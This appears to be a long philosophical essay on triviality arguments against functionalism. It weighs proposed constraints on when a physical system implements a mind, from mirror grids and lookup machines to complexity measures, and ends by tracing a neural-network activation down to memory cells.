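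Two cells are enough to show how the mapping works. Suppose the left cell has a 3 on it and the right cell an 8. After one pass of the light, the left cell shows its 3 together with a small picture of both cells, which we can write as 3(3,8). To find an organisation in which part A goes from P to Q if part B is in S, we count the plain 3 as P, the plain 8 as S, and 3(3,8) as Q. Since 3(3,8) has never appeared before, counting it as Q can't conflict with an earlier assignment. If the right cell had carried a 9, which we might count as R, the left cell would have shown 3(3,9), and we could decide separately what that counts as.

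We can continue in this way indefinitely. Shiller concludes that a large enough grid satisfies any deterministic organisation with no more parts than the grid has cells. That includes the organisation of a human brain, if it is deterministic. He finds it plausible that the grid isn't conscious.

The grid appears to meet both of Chalmers's conditions. Each part has its own cell, so the regions are separate. The transitions also hold counterfactually, because every possible arrangement of numbers produces its own patterns, and the mapping covers them all. Even if someone interfered with the light so that the two cells showed patterns from different histories, the next pattern would record the mixture, and we could label that too. The grid has no inputs, but Chalmers allows combinatorial automata without inputs, partly so that his account can cover people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. The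 philosopher Curtis Brown argues that finite automata of this kind have trivial implementations much like the ones they were meant to avoid.

Chalmers had found nearly the same counterexample. In his version, a system with three components copies the states of all three into each of them at every step. Each component therefore triples in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. No such system could run long enough to match even a second of brain activity, so he thinks no real object threatens computationalism. A mirror grid would run out of room just as quickly, because each cell has to show every other cell, including the pictures already in those cells. Still, Chalmers thinks a correct account should exclude such systems even though they are impossible. He suggests requiring the same causal mechanism behind every instance of a given transition,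 or requiring each part to be causally relevant, but leaves the details to others.

### Scales and buckets

Smaller systems can raise the same problem. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah describes an ordinary weighing scale with a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before and each with its own spot on the pan. The pointer's position shows which weights are present. With eight weights, we can treat each spot as one digit of a binary number and label the pointer's positions "prime" or "not prime" accordingly. A missing weight can stand for 0 at some spots and 1 at others, so with a suitable choice, an empty scale computes that seventeen is prime.

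Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 triviality argument uses a bucket of water. Henry Schiller (not Derek Shiller) sets it out in detail in *The Swapping Constraint*. The argument starts with a vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents. The machine needs three states, one each for holding no money, 5 cents and 10 cents.

| State | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
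|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5 cents, no output | 10 cents, no output |
| 5 cents | 10 cents, no output | Empty, a Coke |
| 10 cents | Empty, a Coke | Empty, a Coke and 5 cents change |

If we drop the coins into the bucket instead, each coin leaves the water in a new physical state that depends on all the earlier coins, and sends out ripples that disturb the air above in a unique way. Godfrey-Smith adds a device that detects these disturbances and gives out a Coke, or a Coke with change, whenever the vending machine would have done so. The water is in a different state after a 5 and a 10, after a 10 and a 5, and after two 10s, but we simply declare that all three states count as "empty".

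The bucket serves as the record of inputs in Chalmers's proof, and the conditions for coins that nobody drops also hold. Godfrey-Smith calls the interface between a system and its surroundings, which in humans includes the retina, the transducer layer. He claims that changing this layer can make any sufficiently complex physical system behave like an intelligent agent. A functionalist who relies on behaviour and allows any mapping would then have to say that the bucket has the agent's mind too. Henry Schiller holds that the argument extends to combinatorial automata, although a single bucket would break the rule about separate regions.

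Godfrey-Smith proposes restricting which physical states we may group together as one functional state. Derek Shiller cites him for two kinds of restriction, one on the boundaries of parts and the other on how natural their states are. Either would limit functionalists' freedom to group states, which they liked because it let them describe minds without considering the underlying physics. Godfrey-Smith thinks they have to give up some of that independence.

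Henry Schiller's own proposal is that two physical states count as the same functional state only if we could swap them without changing how the system goes on to behave. In a vending machine, we could swap the empty state after one sale for the empty state after another, and the machine would work the same way for the next customer. In the bucket, the swapped water would make ripples that the detector wasn't built for, and someone would have to adjust the detector.

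### From "some limit" to "this limit"

These examples give functionalists a reason to accept some limit on which mappings count. Without one, buckets and mirrors would have the organisation of a brain, and functionalism would imply that they are conscious. The material complexity constraint is one possible limit. It seems to exclude the mirror grid, because to explain why a pattern counts as part A being in state Q, we have to work through the grid's whole history and look up what the brain would have done.

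(Someone might reply that the scheme is short after all, because we can state it in a sentence: label each pattern with whatever the brain would have done by then. But the sentence is only short because it leaves the brain's rules and all the calculation to the reader. Shiller's definition concerns the reasoning that leads from the material to a part's state, and here the reasoning is enormous.)

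It doesn't follow that functionalists should accept the constraint. Mallah's remedy instead restricts information. It requires that the physical facts behind one part's state not reveal the states of the other parts, or the earlier states that produced it, except where the functional state itself reveals them. The mirror grid fails this requirement because each cell reveals everything about the grid's past. The table shows how four limits apply to five systems, assuming that each organisation has several parts.

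| System | Counterfactual conditions | Separate regions | Mallah's rule | Material complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, by its history | rule it out | rule it out | rules it out | rules it out |
| Rock with clock and dial | permit it | rule it out | rules it out | rules it out |
| Mirror grid | permit it | permit it | rules it out | rules it out |
| Weighing scale | permit it | permit it | rules it out | unclear |
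| Hall lamps | permit it | rule it out | rules it out | permits it |

Mallah's rule and the material complexity constraint give the same results for the rocks and the grid. They differ on the hall lamps, and perhaps on the scale, whose mapping takes a list of at most 256 entries. Without a threshold, we can't say whether that is too many. But nobody has strong views about what a pair of lamps implements, and neither system is a plausible candidate for consciousness. So the cases that persuade people to accept a limit don't show whether the limit should be based on simplicity. To support the constraint in particular, we would need a system that passes the rival tests, has an intricate mapping and still seems unconscious.

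Shiller doesn't claim otherwise, and he doesn't try to assess the existing proposals from which he drew his idea of integrity. Some of those proposals also require the parts to carry meanings or, as on the mechanistic account of computation, to have a purpose. A rock's intervals have no meaning or purpose, whether we describe them in a simple or a complicated way.

Ma and Kanai offer a more recent rival, which sets two conditions on any computational property that is supposed to matter for consciousness. First, the property must not depend on the labels an observer uses, just as a triangle's angles don't change when we rotate the axes. Second, it must belong to an organisation whose variables constrain one another, which we could test by intervening on them. Ma and Kanai treat both conditions as necessary but don't claim that they are sufficient.

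Ma and Kanai also distinguish three kinds of choice that go into a computational description. An observer may assign labels freely, for example by reading the same voltage trace as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. A scientist divides a system into variables, and experiments can show that the division is bad. Finally, the system's own dynamics may favour one level of detail over another. They think triviality arguments succeed only against theories that locate consciousness in the freely assigned labels.

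The mirror grid's resemblance to a brain seems to come from free labels, since the same grid would resemble any other organisation just as well. If so, Ma and Kanai's account excludes the grid without any measure of simplicity. A defender of the grid could answer that, once we have written the list, it is a plain fact about the cell that its pattern is on the list, and that intervening would confirm all the predicted transitions. Ma and Kanai would then have to use the dynamics to show that the list is at the wrong level of detail. They mention existing measures that might do this, such as how well a system's present state, when set by intervention, distinguishes between its possible next states. So their remedy also depends on a measure, though a different one from Shiller's.

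### A bomb that never goes off

Chalmers, Mallah, and Ma and Kanai all rely on what a system would do in circumstances that don't arise. Derek Shiller has since described a case that makes this reliance look risky, and *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses it at length. A person stands next to a bomb so sensitive that it is likely to explode at every millisecond, but by luck it never does. An explosion would vaporise every part of the person's brain.

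The bystander seems to be conscious. But at each moment, each neuron was most likely to be vaporised next, so most claims of the form "if this neuron is firing, that one will fire next" were false of the bystander's brain. On the face of it, the bystander lacked the organisation that functionalists require.

A definition of the organisation can't ignore all outside forces, because brains need some of them, such as air pressure. If we ignore only abnormal forces, whether someone is conscious depends on what is normal, and so perhaps on what happened to their ancestors or happens to other people. Ignoring only destructive forces doesn't help either, because we can replace the bomb with a device that is very likely to stimulate the visual cortex magnetically but never does. In another version, the bombs are tiny and sit at the synapses inside the person's head, so they aren't outside forces.

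*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* suggests that functionalists look at actual causes instead. On this view, what matters is which brain states actually caused which others, and an explosion that never happened doesn't change that. Ordinary life gives some support to the intuition about the bystander, since drivers and athletes stay conscious through many near misses. The intuition is less trustworthy for the bombs in the synapses, because we have no experience of anything like them.

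Chalmers mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose we block a connection in an inactive part of a system. This changes what the system would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it could change the system's experience. Mark Bishop also replied to Chalmers on this subject in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Shiller thinks that functionalists can't give up these counterfactual conditions, since functionalism would be absurd without them.

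The material complexity constraint doesn't solve the problem. The bystander's neurons are as easy to read as anyone's, but the constraint only adds a requirement. The conditional claims must still be true, and the bomb makes some of them false. Simplicity couldn't replace the conditional claims either, because a film of a brain with one dot for each neuron has a very simple mapping even though the dots don't affect one another.

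Replacing the conditionals with actual causes would exclude the film, but it might readmit Putnam's rock, because the rock's state in the first minute did help to cause its state in the second. We would then have to explain why "r1 or r4" isn't a proper causal state. Simplicity could provide a reason, as could Godfrey-Smith's restrictions on lumping states together. A functionalist who responds to the bomb this way therefore needs such a limit more than Chalmers did.

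## The lookup machine and how simplicity could be measured

Two of Shiller's other cases come closer to isolating material complexity than the rock or the mirror grid. One is a machine that stores an entire brain state as a single number. The other is a giant brain that resembles a human mind only when someone reads it through a spreadsheet.

### The Number Mapper

Shiller's Number Mapper is a computer with a very long table in its memory and three registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. To make the table, someone first gives an arbitrary number to every state a human brain could be in, every set of perceptions it could receive and every piece of behaviour it could produce. For each pairing of a brain state with a set of perceptions, the table then lists the brain state and behaviour that would follow in a normal human. The machine repeats the same cycle:

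1. The number for the current perceptions arrives in the first register.
2. The processor looks up that number together with the number in the second register, which stands for the current brain state.
3. It writes the number of the next brain state into the second register and the number of the resulting behaviour into the third.

The machine would behave like a person if it were connected to a suitable robot body. It has no neurons, but conditions on its second register can correspond to them. A given neuron counts as firing whenever the register holds the number of any brain state in which that neuron fires. Shiller calls this a "tremendously disjunctive property", but he considers it as determinate as the states of our own brains. The counterfactual conditions hold too, because the table covers every brain state. If we overwrote the second register with another state's number, the machine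 would continue as a brain in that state would.

Nobody could build a Number Mapper, because its table needs at least one entry for each joint state of the organisation. An organisation with only 300 two-state parts has about 2 × 10^90 joint states, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Shiller still thinks such pure cases are useful, because our intuitions about buildable systems are weaker. He regards digital computers as mixed cases that share some features with the pure ones.

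Shiller lists two constraints that the machine violates, separateness and the naturalness of states. Separateness requires different parts to depend on different pieces of material, but every part depends on the same register. The states are not natural because the numbers that count as the same psychological state have nothing physical in common. By his definitions, the machine also seems to lack causal integration, since the number does nothing until the processor replaces it. But it has good continuity, because the same register holds the brain state throughout.

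The Number Mapper therefore doesn't isolate material complexity. Suppose we change its code so that each neuron has its own digit in the second register, 1 for firing and 0 for not firing. The mapping is now as simple as that of Block's nation with one citizen per neuron, and separateness is no longer a problem. But the machine still looks up each new state in a table. Anyone who found the original plainly unconscious will probably feel the same about the new version, which suggests that the lookup bothers them more than the code does.

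### The brain and the spreadsheet

Dung and Kersten report the other case from the *Synthese* article. A massive brain contains trillions of neurons that fire in apparently arbitrary patterns. A spreadsheet gives rules for interpreting each neuron's state and how the neurons interact. The spreadsheet has no effect on the brain, but if we apply its rules in sequence, the reinterpreted activity exactly mirrors the functional dynamics of a human brain. Unless we limit what counts as implementation, we may have to concede that this match makes the massive brain conscious.

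This case comes much closer to isolating material complexity. The neurons last over time and act on one another directly, so the system seems to have continuity and causal integration. If the rules assign one functional part to each neuron, the parts are also separate. The odd thing about the system is how complex the rules must be to map the firing of its neurons to the states of a human mind.

However, people may reject the massive brain because they suspect that its correspondence to a human mind comes entirely from the spreadsheet, as the wall's comes from its labels. Dung and Kersten don't say in their summary whether the same rules would still have worked if the brain had received a different stimulus. If not, Chalmers's counterfactual conditions exclude the system, however simple or complex the rules are. If they would have worked, the brain's own dynamics must correspond systematically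 to a human's, and it is less obvious that the human mind is missing.

The massive brain has more than ten times as many neurons as ours, so it may also have a mind of its own. We therefore have to ask whether it has the human experiences described by the spreadsheet in addition to any others, not just whether it is conscious. Someone might say no simply because they are reluctant to attribute two minds to one brain.

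### Three codes for ten parts

Shiller's definition suggests two ways to measure how complex a mapping is: the length of the chain of reasoning that explains why a part is in a given state, and the number of separate facts about the material that the explanation needs. A third measure could be the length of the shortest description of the mapping.

An organisation with ten parts, each of which is on or off, has 2^10, or 1,024, joint states. A machine stores the current state in ten memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, so the cells also have 1,024 possible patterns. We can match the patterns to the states in many ways.

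In a plain code, each part has its own cell. There are 10! ways to pair the cells with the parts, and in each cell 1 can mean either on or off. This gives 10! × 2^10, or about 3.7 billion, plain codes. Specifying one takes about 32 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

In an arbitrary code, any pattern can stand for any joint state, as in the Number Mapper. There are 1,024! such codes, so specifying one takes about 8,769 bits, which is log2(1,024!). Describing even a single part means picking out the 512 patterns, of the 1,024, in which it counts as on, and this takes about 1,019 bits. In a plain code, describing a part only means picking one cell and saying what its 1 means, which takes between four and five bits.

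The gap between plain and arbitrary codes grows very quickly with the number of parts. With two parts, a plain code takes 3 bits and an arbitrary one takes 4.6. With twenty parts, a plain code takes about 81 bits and an arbitrary one about 19.5 million. The hall lamps, where part B is whether the two lamps match, use one of the arbitrary codes that are not plain. Their mapping is only slightly more complex than that of the desk lamps because there are only two parts.

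A scrambled code is harder to classify. To read it, we treat the ten digits as a binary number, multiply by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after dividing by 1,024 and reverse the result's ten binary digits. If the cells hold 6, the first round gives 33, or 0000100001 in binary, which reversed is 1000010000, or 528. A second round turns 528 into 809. After 500 rounds, we read the result with a plain code. The recipe fits in one line of about 60 characters in a common programming language, so together with the plain code it takes about 500 bits.

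| | Plain code | Arbitrary code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | about 32 bits | about 8,769 bits | about 500 bits |
| Cells to inspect for one part | 1 | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| Steps to read one part | look at the cell | read the cells, consult the list | 500 rounds of arithmetic |

The plain code is the simplest on every measure. The ranking of the other two depends on the measure used. The arbitrary code has by far the longest description, while the scrambled code needs by far the longest chain of steps. Counting the cells doesn't distinguish them.

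The length of the chain also depends on which explanation we choose. Someone could work through the 500 rounds once for each pattern, write down the results and use the list from then on. The mapping would be the same, but reading a part would take only two steps. If an explanation may use a list of any length, no mapping needs more than two steps. A defender of the constraint who wants to count steps therefore has to count the length of the list too, and decide how to weigh the two against each other.

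### The shortest description

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* defines it as the number of 1s and 0s needed to specify a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, that reproduces a given message. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it. *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989) extends the measure to a physical system, an idealised gas.

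The figure of 8,769 bits comes from counting the possible codes. Some codes, including the scrambled code, have much shorter descriptions, but they are very rare because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible codes. Fewer than one code in 2^100 has a description more than 100 bits shorter than that figure.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to decide what a physical system computes. He treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, such as pressing the button between the desk lamps. The system must also have a counterpart to whatever is true of the machine in circumstances that don't arise. Among interpretations that meet these requirements, we should prefer the simplest.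 *Really Real Patterns* (2022) extends the approach to beliefs and desires, arguing that if a system really has a certain pattern, a short program can compute our interpretation of it.

Millhouse's criterion shows that a defender of the material complexity constraint could replace "relatively simple" with something more exact, although the criterion is about computation in general and doesn't say that complexity prevents consciousness. Other formal measures would give different results. The physicist Charles Bennett advocates logical depth, which is roughly how long it takes to produce something from its shortest description. The scrambled code is deep unless there is a shortcut through the 500 rounds. A typical arbitrary code is shallow, because its shortest description is little more than the list itself. On this measure, the Number Mapper's mapping would count as simple. A forum post,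 *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposes another measure, on the grounds that a function can also be simple because many different programs compute it.

### Which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. We could design a programming language in which our arbitrary code is a single basic command. Its description would then take a few bits, while a plain code would need thousands. A standard result is that switching between two general-purpose languages changes any description's length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. For very long strings, this amount hardly matters. But if the translator contains our list, the fixed amount is about 8,769 bits, which is the whole difference we wanted to measure.

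In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) makes a related argument about learning, that simplicity is a property of form, while the ability to generalise is a property of function, and any correlation between them depends on interpretation. If consciousness is also a matter of function, a defender of the constraint has to explain why the form of a description should affect whether a system is conscious.

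Philosophers know a version of this problem from the colour "grue". As Shiller states it, a thing first seen before the year 2000 is grue if it is blue, and any other thing is grue if it is green. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Someone who had grown up with grue and bleen could define blue and green in the same way, with blue as "grue if first seen before 2000, and bleen otherwise". The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so form alone can't justify preferring blue to grue, even though the definitions of grue and bleen look contrived.

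David Lewis's theory of naturalness offers a solution. On this account, some fundamental properties, perhaps charge, spin and mass, are perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the simpler their definitions are in terms of the fundamental ones. Blue is more natural than grue because it has a shorter definition in those terms. Naturalness is thus a kind of description length, measured in a language fixed by the world's fundamental properties rather than by our choice.

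Shiller lists naturalness as a separate constraint, which differs from material complexity in the terms its definitions start from. An army's state is easy to describe in terms of soldiers and rifles, but describing a soldier in terms of charge and spin would take an immense amount of text. Describing a corporation's state in those terms would take even more text than describing an army's, but both descriptions would be too long to write out, and the difference would be a small fraction of their length.

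Starting from soldiers and rifles avoids this, but then we need to know which material objects belong on the list. Shiller defines material complexity in terms of "an underlying ontology of material objects". He had allowed interpretive carvings, whose parts may be mere conditions, partly so that functionalists would not have to settle which objects exist. If the constraint is to give objective answers, we still have to settle that question when we choose a language for measuring complexity.

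### How much simplicity is enough?

Even if we agree on a language, we still need to decide how long a description may be. The limit can't be a fixed number of bits and would have to depend on the number of parts. In Block's nation with one citizen per neuron, the mapping is about as simple as it could be, but listing which citizen stands for which of 10^11 neurons would take about 3.6 trillion bits if the citizens were in no particular order. Our arbitrary code for ten parts takes only 8,769 bits. Per part, the nation needs about 36 bits and the arbitrary code about 877, so the nation's mapping counts as simpler, as it should. But we have no way to decide where between 36 and 877 to put the limit, or whether it belongs in that range.

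Shiller distinguishes absolute and relative versions of the naturalness constraint, and a constraint on material complexity could take either form. An absolute version sets a minimum standard for every carving, while a relative version allows a complicated carving if the relevant alternatives are not much simpler. Shiller admits that neither version has an obvious threshold.

Millhouse's criterion is relative, since it ranks interpretations of the same system. The Number Mapper does badly under a relative test because we can describe it far more simply as a machine that looks up pairs of numbers. But the test might be too lenient with the massive brain. If every interpretation of it as a mind were equally complex, the interpretation of it as a human mind would have no simpler rival, and only an absolute limit on complexity would exclude it.

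A relative test may also be too strict, because systems often have several correct descriptions at different levels. In a 2006 article in *Minds and Machines*, Joslin objected that features of ordinary computers, such as virtual memory, make the mapping from hardware to software very complex, even though the software is certainly running. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity and that the cases may even favour simplicity criteria. He then raises a new problem for such criteria and offers a tentative solution.

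### The work of reading the mapping

We could also measure the computing power needed to carry out the mapping. Aaronson (2011) proposes something like this in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, in response to the claim that a waterfall can play chess. That claim, like Searle's claim about his wall, relies on free labelling, with the water's initial states standing for chess positions and its final states for good moves.

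Aaronson points out that using the waterfall to play chess would require a procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the water and then reads off a good move from the final state. He thinks such a procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If so, it is an objective fact that the waterfall contributes nothing.

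Aaronson takes the underlying rule from computer science. Theorists often compare two problems by translating one into the other. If the translator is powerful enough to solve the original problem, it can ignore the other one and just give the answer, so we learn nothing about how the two compare. For problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, theorists therefore often restrict the translator to a very small memory. Aaronson suggests the same rule for claims about minds and waterfalls. To show that two computations are equivalent, we have to translate between them with a procedure too weak to perform either one by itself.

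This rule seems to exclude the mirror grid, since we can't label its patterns without working out what the brain would do. It doesn't clearly exclude the Number Mapper. To read the second register, we need a list of which number stands for which brain state, but however long that list is, it doesn't contain any information about which state comes next. That information is in the machine's own table, which the machine uses to get from one state to the next.

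The two systems are complex in different ways. The mirror grid's labels have a fairly short description but take an enormous number of steps to work out, whereas the Number Mapper has an enormous list that takes one step to use. To exclude both systems, a defender of the constraint needs a measure that counts both kinds of complexity.

Aaronson's rule is also hard to apply to minds because it concerns problems that can grow without limit, such as chess on larger and larger boards, whereas a brain has a fixed size. Aaronson discusses a similar worry about chess on the ordinary board. Perfect play there takes about 10^60 steps, which technically counts as manageable because it is a constant. The usual reply is that absurdly large constants rarely turn up in practice. This reply doesn't work for the Number Mapper, which needs a table of that kind of size and is possible only in principle.

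Aaronson also considers the objection that everything depends on how we encode the problem. Factoring, for example, is trivial if each number is written as a list of its prime factors. He answers that if an encoding already contains the solution to chess, we can no longer reasonably call the task "simulating a waterfall". This is a good answer for chess, because we know what a reasonable encoding of chess looks like. For consciousness, we would again need something about the world to make one encoding more reasonable than another.

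### Telling tables from mechanisms

A lookup table may fail for reasons unrelated to simplicity. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) revise their earlier theory that a system's functional states depend only on how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Under that theory, a lookup table is equivalent to any system whose responses it reproduces. Their new theory also considers what happens inside the system when we interfere with its internal variables.

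They illustrate the difference with a system that has two variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y. If the input is 0, y takes the old value of x, and if the input is 1, it takes the opposite value. The output is x. Kanai and Ma compare three machines that produce the same outputs:

- A recurrent machine keeps x and y in two registers and overwrites them at every step.
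- An unfolded machine has fresh components for each step, wired in a chain, so it works only up to a fixed number of steps.
- A table stores the correct output for every history of inputs.

Suppose we want to hold y at 1 for the whole run. In the recurrent machine, we clamp one register. In the unfolded machine, we have to set a separate component for each step. The table has nothing to clamp, unless an interpreter picks out some of its addresses and calls them y. The machines therefore give the same outputs for the same inputs but differ in their internal structure. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having a component that lasts through the run matters for consciousness. They also concede that an exact match is too much to expect of realistic systems, and propose an approximate version.

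Unlike a table of input histories, the Number Mapper stores brain states. We can turn on one part of a brain state by replacing the number in the second register with the number for the same state with that part on, and the machine will continue correctly. But in our example with ten parts and an arbitrary code, we have to change about five of the ten digits on average, and which ones depends on the other nine parts. Kanai and Ma say that a table passes only if it contains stable components that play the causal roles of the variables. The Number Mapper doesn't seem to have any, but the rebuilt version with one digit per neuron does, so it has a better claim to pass.

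For these two machines, Kanai and Ma's test and a test of simplicity seem to agree. They could disagree about a machine in which each part has its own block of ten cells, and an arbitrary half of the block's 1,024 patterns means "on". Each part would then have its own component that we could set directly, but specifying when a part is on would still take about 1,019 bits. This machine's main oddity is its complicated code, so it isolates material complexity better than the Number Mapper does. It is also much less clear that this machine lacks consciousness.

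### How far to trust the intuitions

Shiller admits that his cases rarely isolate one constraint, and the Number Mapper is an example. Two of his other cases seem unconscious even though their mappings are simple. In the Brain Pointer, a wall holds a frozen human brain for every possible brain state, and a computer moves an arrow to whichever brain would come next. To find a neuron's state, we look at that neuron in the brain the arrow points to. In the Neural Anthology, a publisher issues a yearly atlas that shows every neuron of one brain, and the editors work out each edition from the last. To find a neuron's state, we turn to its page in the current edition.

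Shiller finds it plausible that neither system is conscious, and most readers would probably agree. The frozen brains and printed pages do nothing themselves, and the material changes from one moment or edition to the next. A lack of causal integration and continuity therefore better explains these intuitions, which can't come from a complicated mapping. The Number Mapper's stored number also does nothing, so the same explanation may work there.

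When Shiller posted a summary of the working paper online in 2023, a reader replied that all of the examples seemed conscious to him. He found the arguments unconvincing but hard to argue against, and asked whether there were any that didn't rely on a weird example. Shiller answered that he had little sympathy for arguments from intuition, but that there isn't much else to go on for systems so different from us. He still thought the mirror grid should be compelling, because nothing about it is mind-like and it is just complex enough for us to read any structure into it. He argued that anyone who accepts that it is conscious should probably think everything is.

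This reply works for the mirror grid but not for the Number Mapper. Its table contains the transitions of a human brain, and a new code wouldn't make it match whatever organisation we chose. The reader could accept that the Number Mapper is conscious without having to say the same of rocks and walls.

Shiller also gave an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about strange systems. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of why rocks and walls don't implement minds, and on plausible readings, some of these would exclude today's computers too. Someone who can't tell which account is right should therefore be less confident that such computers could be conscious. This is a reason for caution about constraints in general, and it doesn't support material complexity over the others.

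Dung and Kersten have two further doubts about the thought experiments. First, they expect many people to attribute consciousness to the systems after realising that the systems may behave exactly like humans and describe their experiences at length. Second, even people who find the systems unconscious needn't accept a constraint on implementation, because the intuition that the Number Mapper feels nothing fits equally well with the view that computation isn't enough for consciousness.

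We can't settle the matter by asking the machine. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an artificial system comes up with ideas about consciousness without coaching, for example by wondering about an afterlife or mourning the dead. Shiller points out that the Number Mapper would do whatever a human would, so it would pass this test. Our own introspection can't help us choose among the constraints that we all meet, because it can only rule out those we fail.

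That leaves general standards for good theories. Shiller describes a theory on which a system is conscious if it has a global workspace or is a toaster. This theory agrees with the plain workspace theory about every system whose consciousness we can check directly, and we reject it only because it is arbitrary. A simplicity requirement is not arbitrary in this way, but neither are several other constraints, and Shiller warns that the world may be less elegant than we hope. He told another reader of his post that the project had lowered his confidence in functionalism without raising it in any rival. One reason was that many arguments for functionalism also rest on intuitions about cases, and it is hard to know why we should trust those.

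## An artificial neural network in computer memory

Nobody could build a Number Mapper or a large mirror grid, but Shiller also applies his constraints to machines that exist. Most of today's AI systems are artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node has an activation, a number for how active it is, and each connection between nodes has a number called a weight. A program computes a node's activation by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by the weight of its connection to the node, adding up the results, and usually applying a simple function to the total. If a network had the organisation that consciousness requires, its nodes would be the obvious candidates for the functional parts, and their activations would be the states.

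Shiller writes that a computer is "more like a corporation and a brain more like an army". A brain scan shows roughly which circuits are active, much as a satellite image shows where an army's troops are. We would learn far less from an X-ray of a computer, because the significance of anything in its memory depends on records and instructions elsewhere, like the paperwork behind Larkin Toys's bankruptcy. The claim that brains are so easy to read needs separate evidence. We can check the claim about computers by following one activation down to the hardware.

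### One activation, 32 memory cells

Suppose a layer has 4,096 nodes and the network is working on several inputs at once, such as questions from different users. The program keeps the activations in an array of numbers with one row for each input and one column for each node. Programmers usually count from zero, so row 2, column 5 holds the sixth node's activation for the third input. Let this activation be 2.5. We can find it in the hardware as follows, using made-up addresses.

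1. Find the array. The program's main record of the network contains pointers, which are numbers that give the locations of other data. One pointer leads to a record of the layer, and a pointer in that record leads to the start of the array, at address 209,715,200.
2. Work out how far into the array the activation lies. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so a row takes up 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bytes. Two full rows and five more numbers come to 2 × 16,384 + 5 × 4 = 32,788 bytes.
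3. Add this offset to the starting address. The result, 209,747,988, is a virtual address, which means that it belongs to a numbering scheme that the operating system has set up for this program.
4. Translate the virtual address into a physical one. The computer divides memory into pages of 4,096 bytes. The offset is 8 pages plus 20 bytes, and the array starts at the beginning of virtual page 51,200, so the activation lies 20 bytes into page 51,208. A list called the page table pairs that page with page 9,317 of the physical memory. The physical address is therefore 9,317 × 4,096 + 20 = 38,162,452.
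5. Inspect the cells. Each byte has eight binary digits, and in ordinary main memory each digit has its own cell, a tiny capacitor that either holds a charge or doesn't. The 32 cells read 0 10000000 01000000000000000000000.
6. Decode the number. In the standard 4-byte format, the first digit gives the sign, the next eight give a power of two and the rest give a fraction. Here the result is 2 × 1.25, or 2.5.

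To explain why those cells count as a node with an activation of 2.5, we have to go through the steps in reverse. Examining the cells alone isn't enough, because data in memory are untyped, meaning nothing stored with them shows what kind of data they are. The same 32 digits are 1,075,838,976 when read as a whole number, and 2.0625 and 0 when read as a pair of 2-byte numbers in a common format. The right reading depends on how the program uses them, and Shiller points out that two programs with access to the same region of memory may interpret it differently.

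The memory also has no markers for where the array, or each number in it, begins and ends. A compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, builds the arithmetic of step 2 into those instructions. If the instructions used a width of 2,048 instead of 4,096, the same 32 cells would hold row 4, column 5, which is the activation for a different input. The program even determines which nodes each weight connects. The weights between two layers form another array, and the weight in row 5, column 9 could belong to the connection from node 5 to node 9 or from node 9 to node 5, depending on whether the program works along the rows or down the columns.

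Neighbours in the array may also be far apart in physical memory. The page table might pair virtual page 51,207 with physical page 88,014. Each row of our array takes up exactly four pages, so a node's activations for two successive inputs are always on different pages, which may be at opposite ends of physical memory.

The pointers, the page table and the program's instructions are themselves patterns of charge in memory. We would have to interpret them before using them to interpret the activation, just as we need earlier documents to make sense of a bankruptcy filing. The comparison with a corporation works well so far.

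### What changes on an accelerator

Large networks usually run on accelerators, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply the same instructions to many pieces of data at once. The procedure for finding an activation is similar, but some figures change. Many networks use 2-byte numbers, which would put our activation 16,394 bytes into the array. GPUs can also use much larger pages. With 4-byte numbers and 2-megabyte pages, 128 rows fit on one page, so the page table scatters the activations much less.

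Hardware and software also frequently move data between main memory, several levels of cache and the registers that processors work from, as Shiller describes in his 2026 paper. While a processor is working on our activation, copies may exist in several of these places, and the one in main memory may be out of date. A scheme for reading the node's state then has to specify which copy counts at each moment.

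The processors don't have fixed roles either. The same GPU cores handle different layers and different users' inputs in rapid succession, and one GPU can work on dozens or hundreds of inputs at once. In a data centre, different processors may produce different parts of a single reply. Shiller says it may also make sense to process the user's text and generate the reply separately, since the two stages have different requirements.

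This movement is a bigger problem for continuity than for simplicity. At any one instant, tracing an activation to its cells needn't take more steps than in the example, and large pages make it a little simpler. Shiller describes GPUs in general terms and doesn't trace a value through a particular chip, so we can't tell from his account how many steps a real accelerator adds or saves.

### A long chain with a short description

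The steps behind an activation are systematic, unlike those behind Larkin's bankruptcy, which vary from case to case and depend on many people's intentions. One formula locates every number in the array, and one format decodes them all. A possible objection to the comparison with a corporation is therefore that the whole mapping may have a short description, even if it is tedious to follow.

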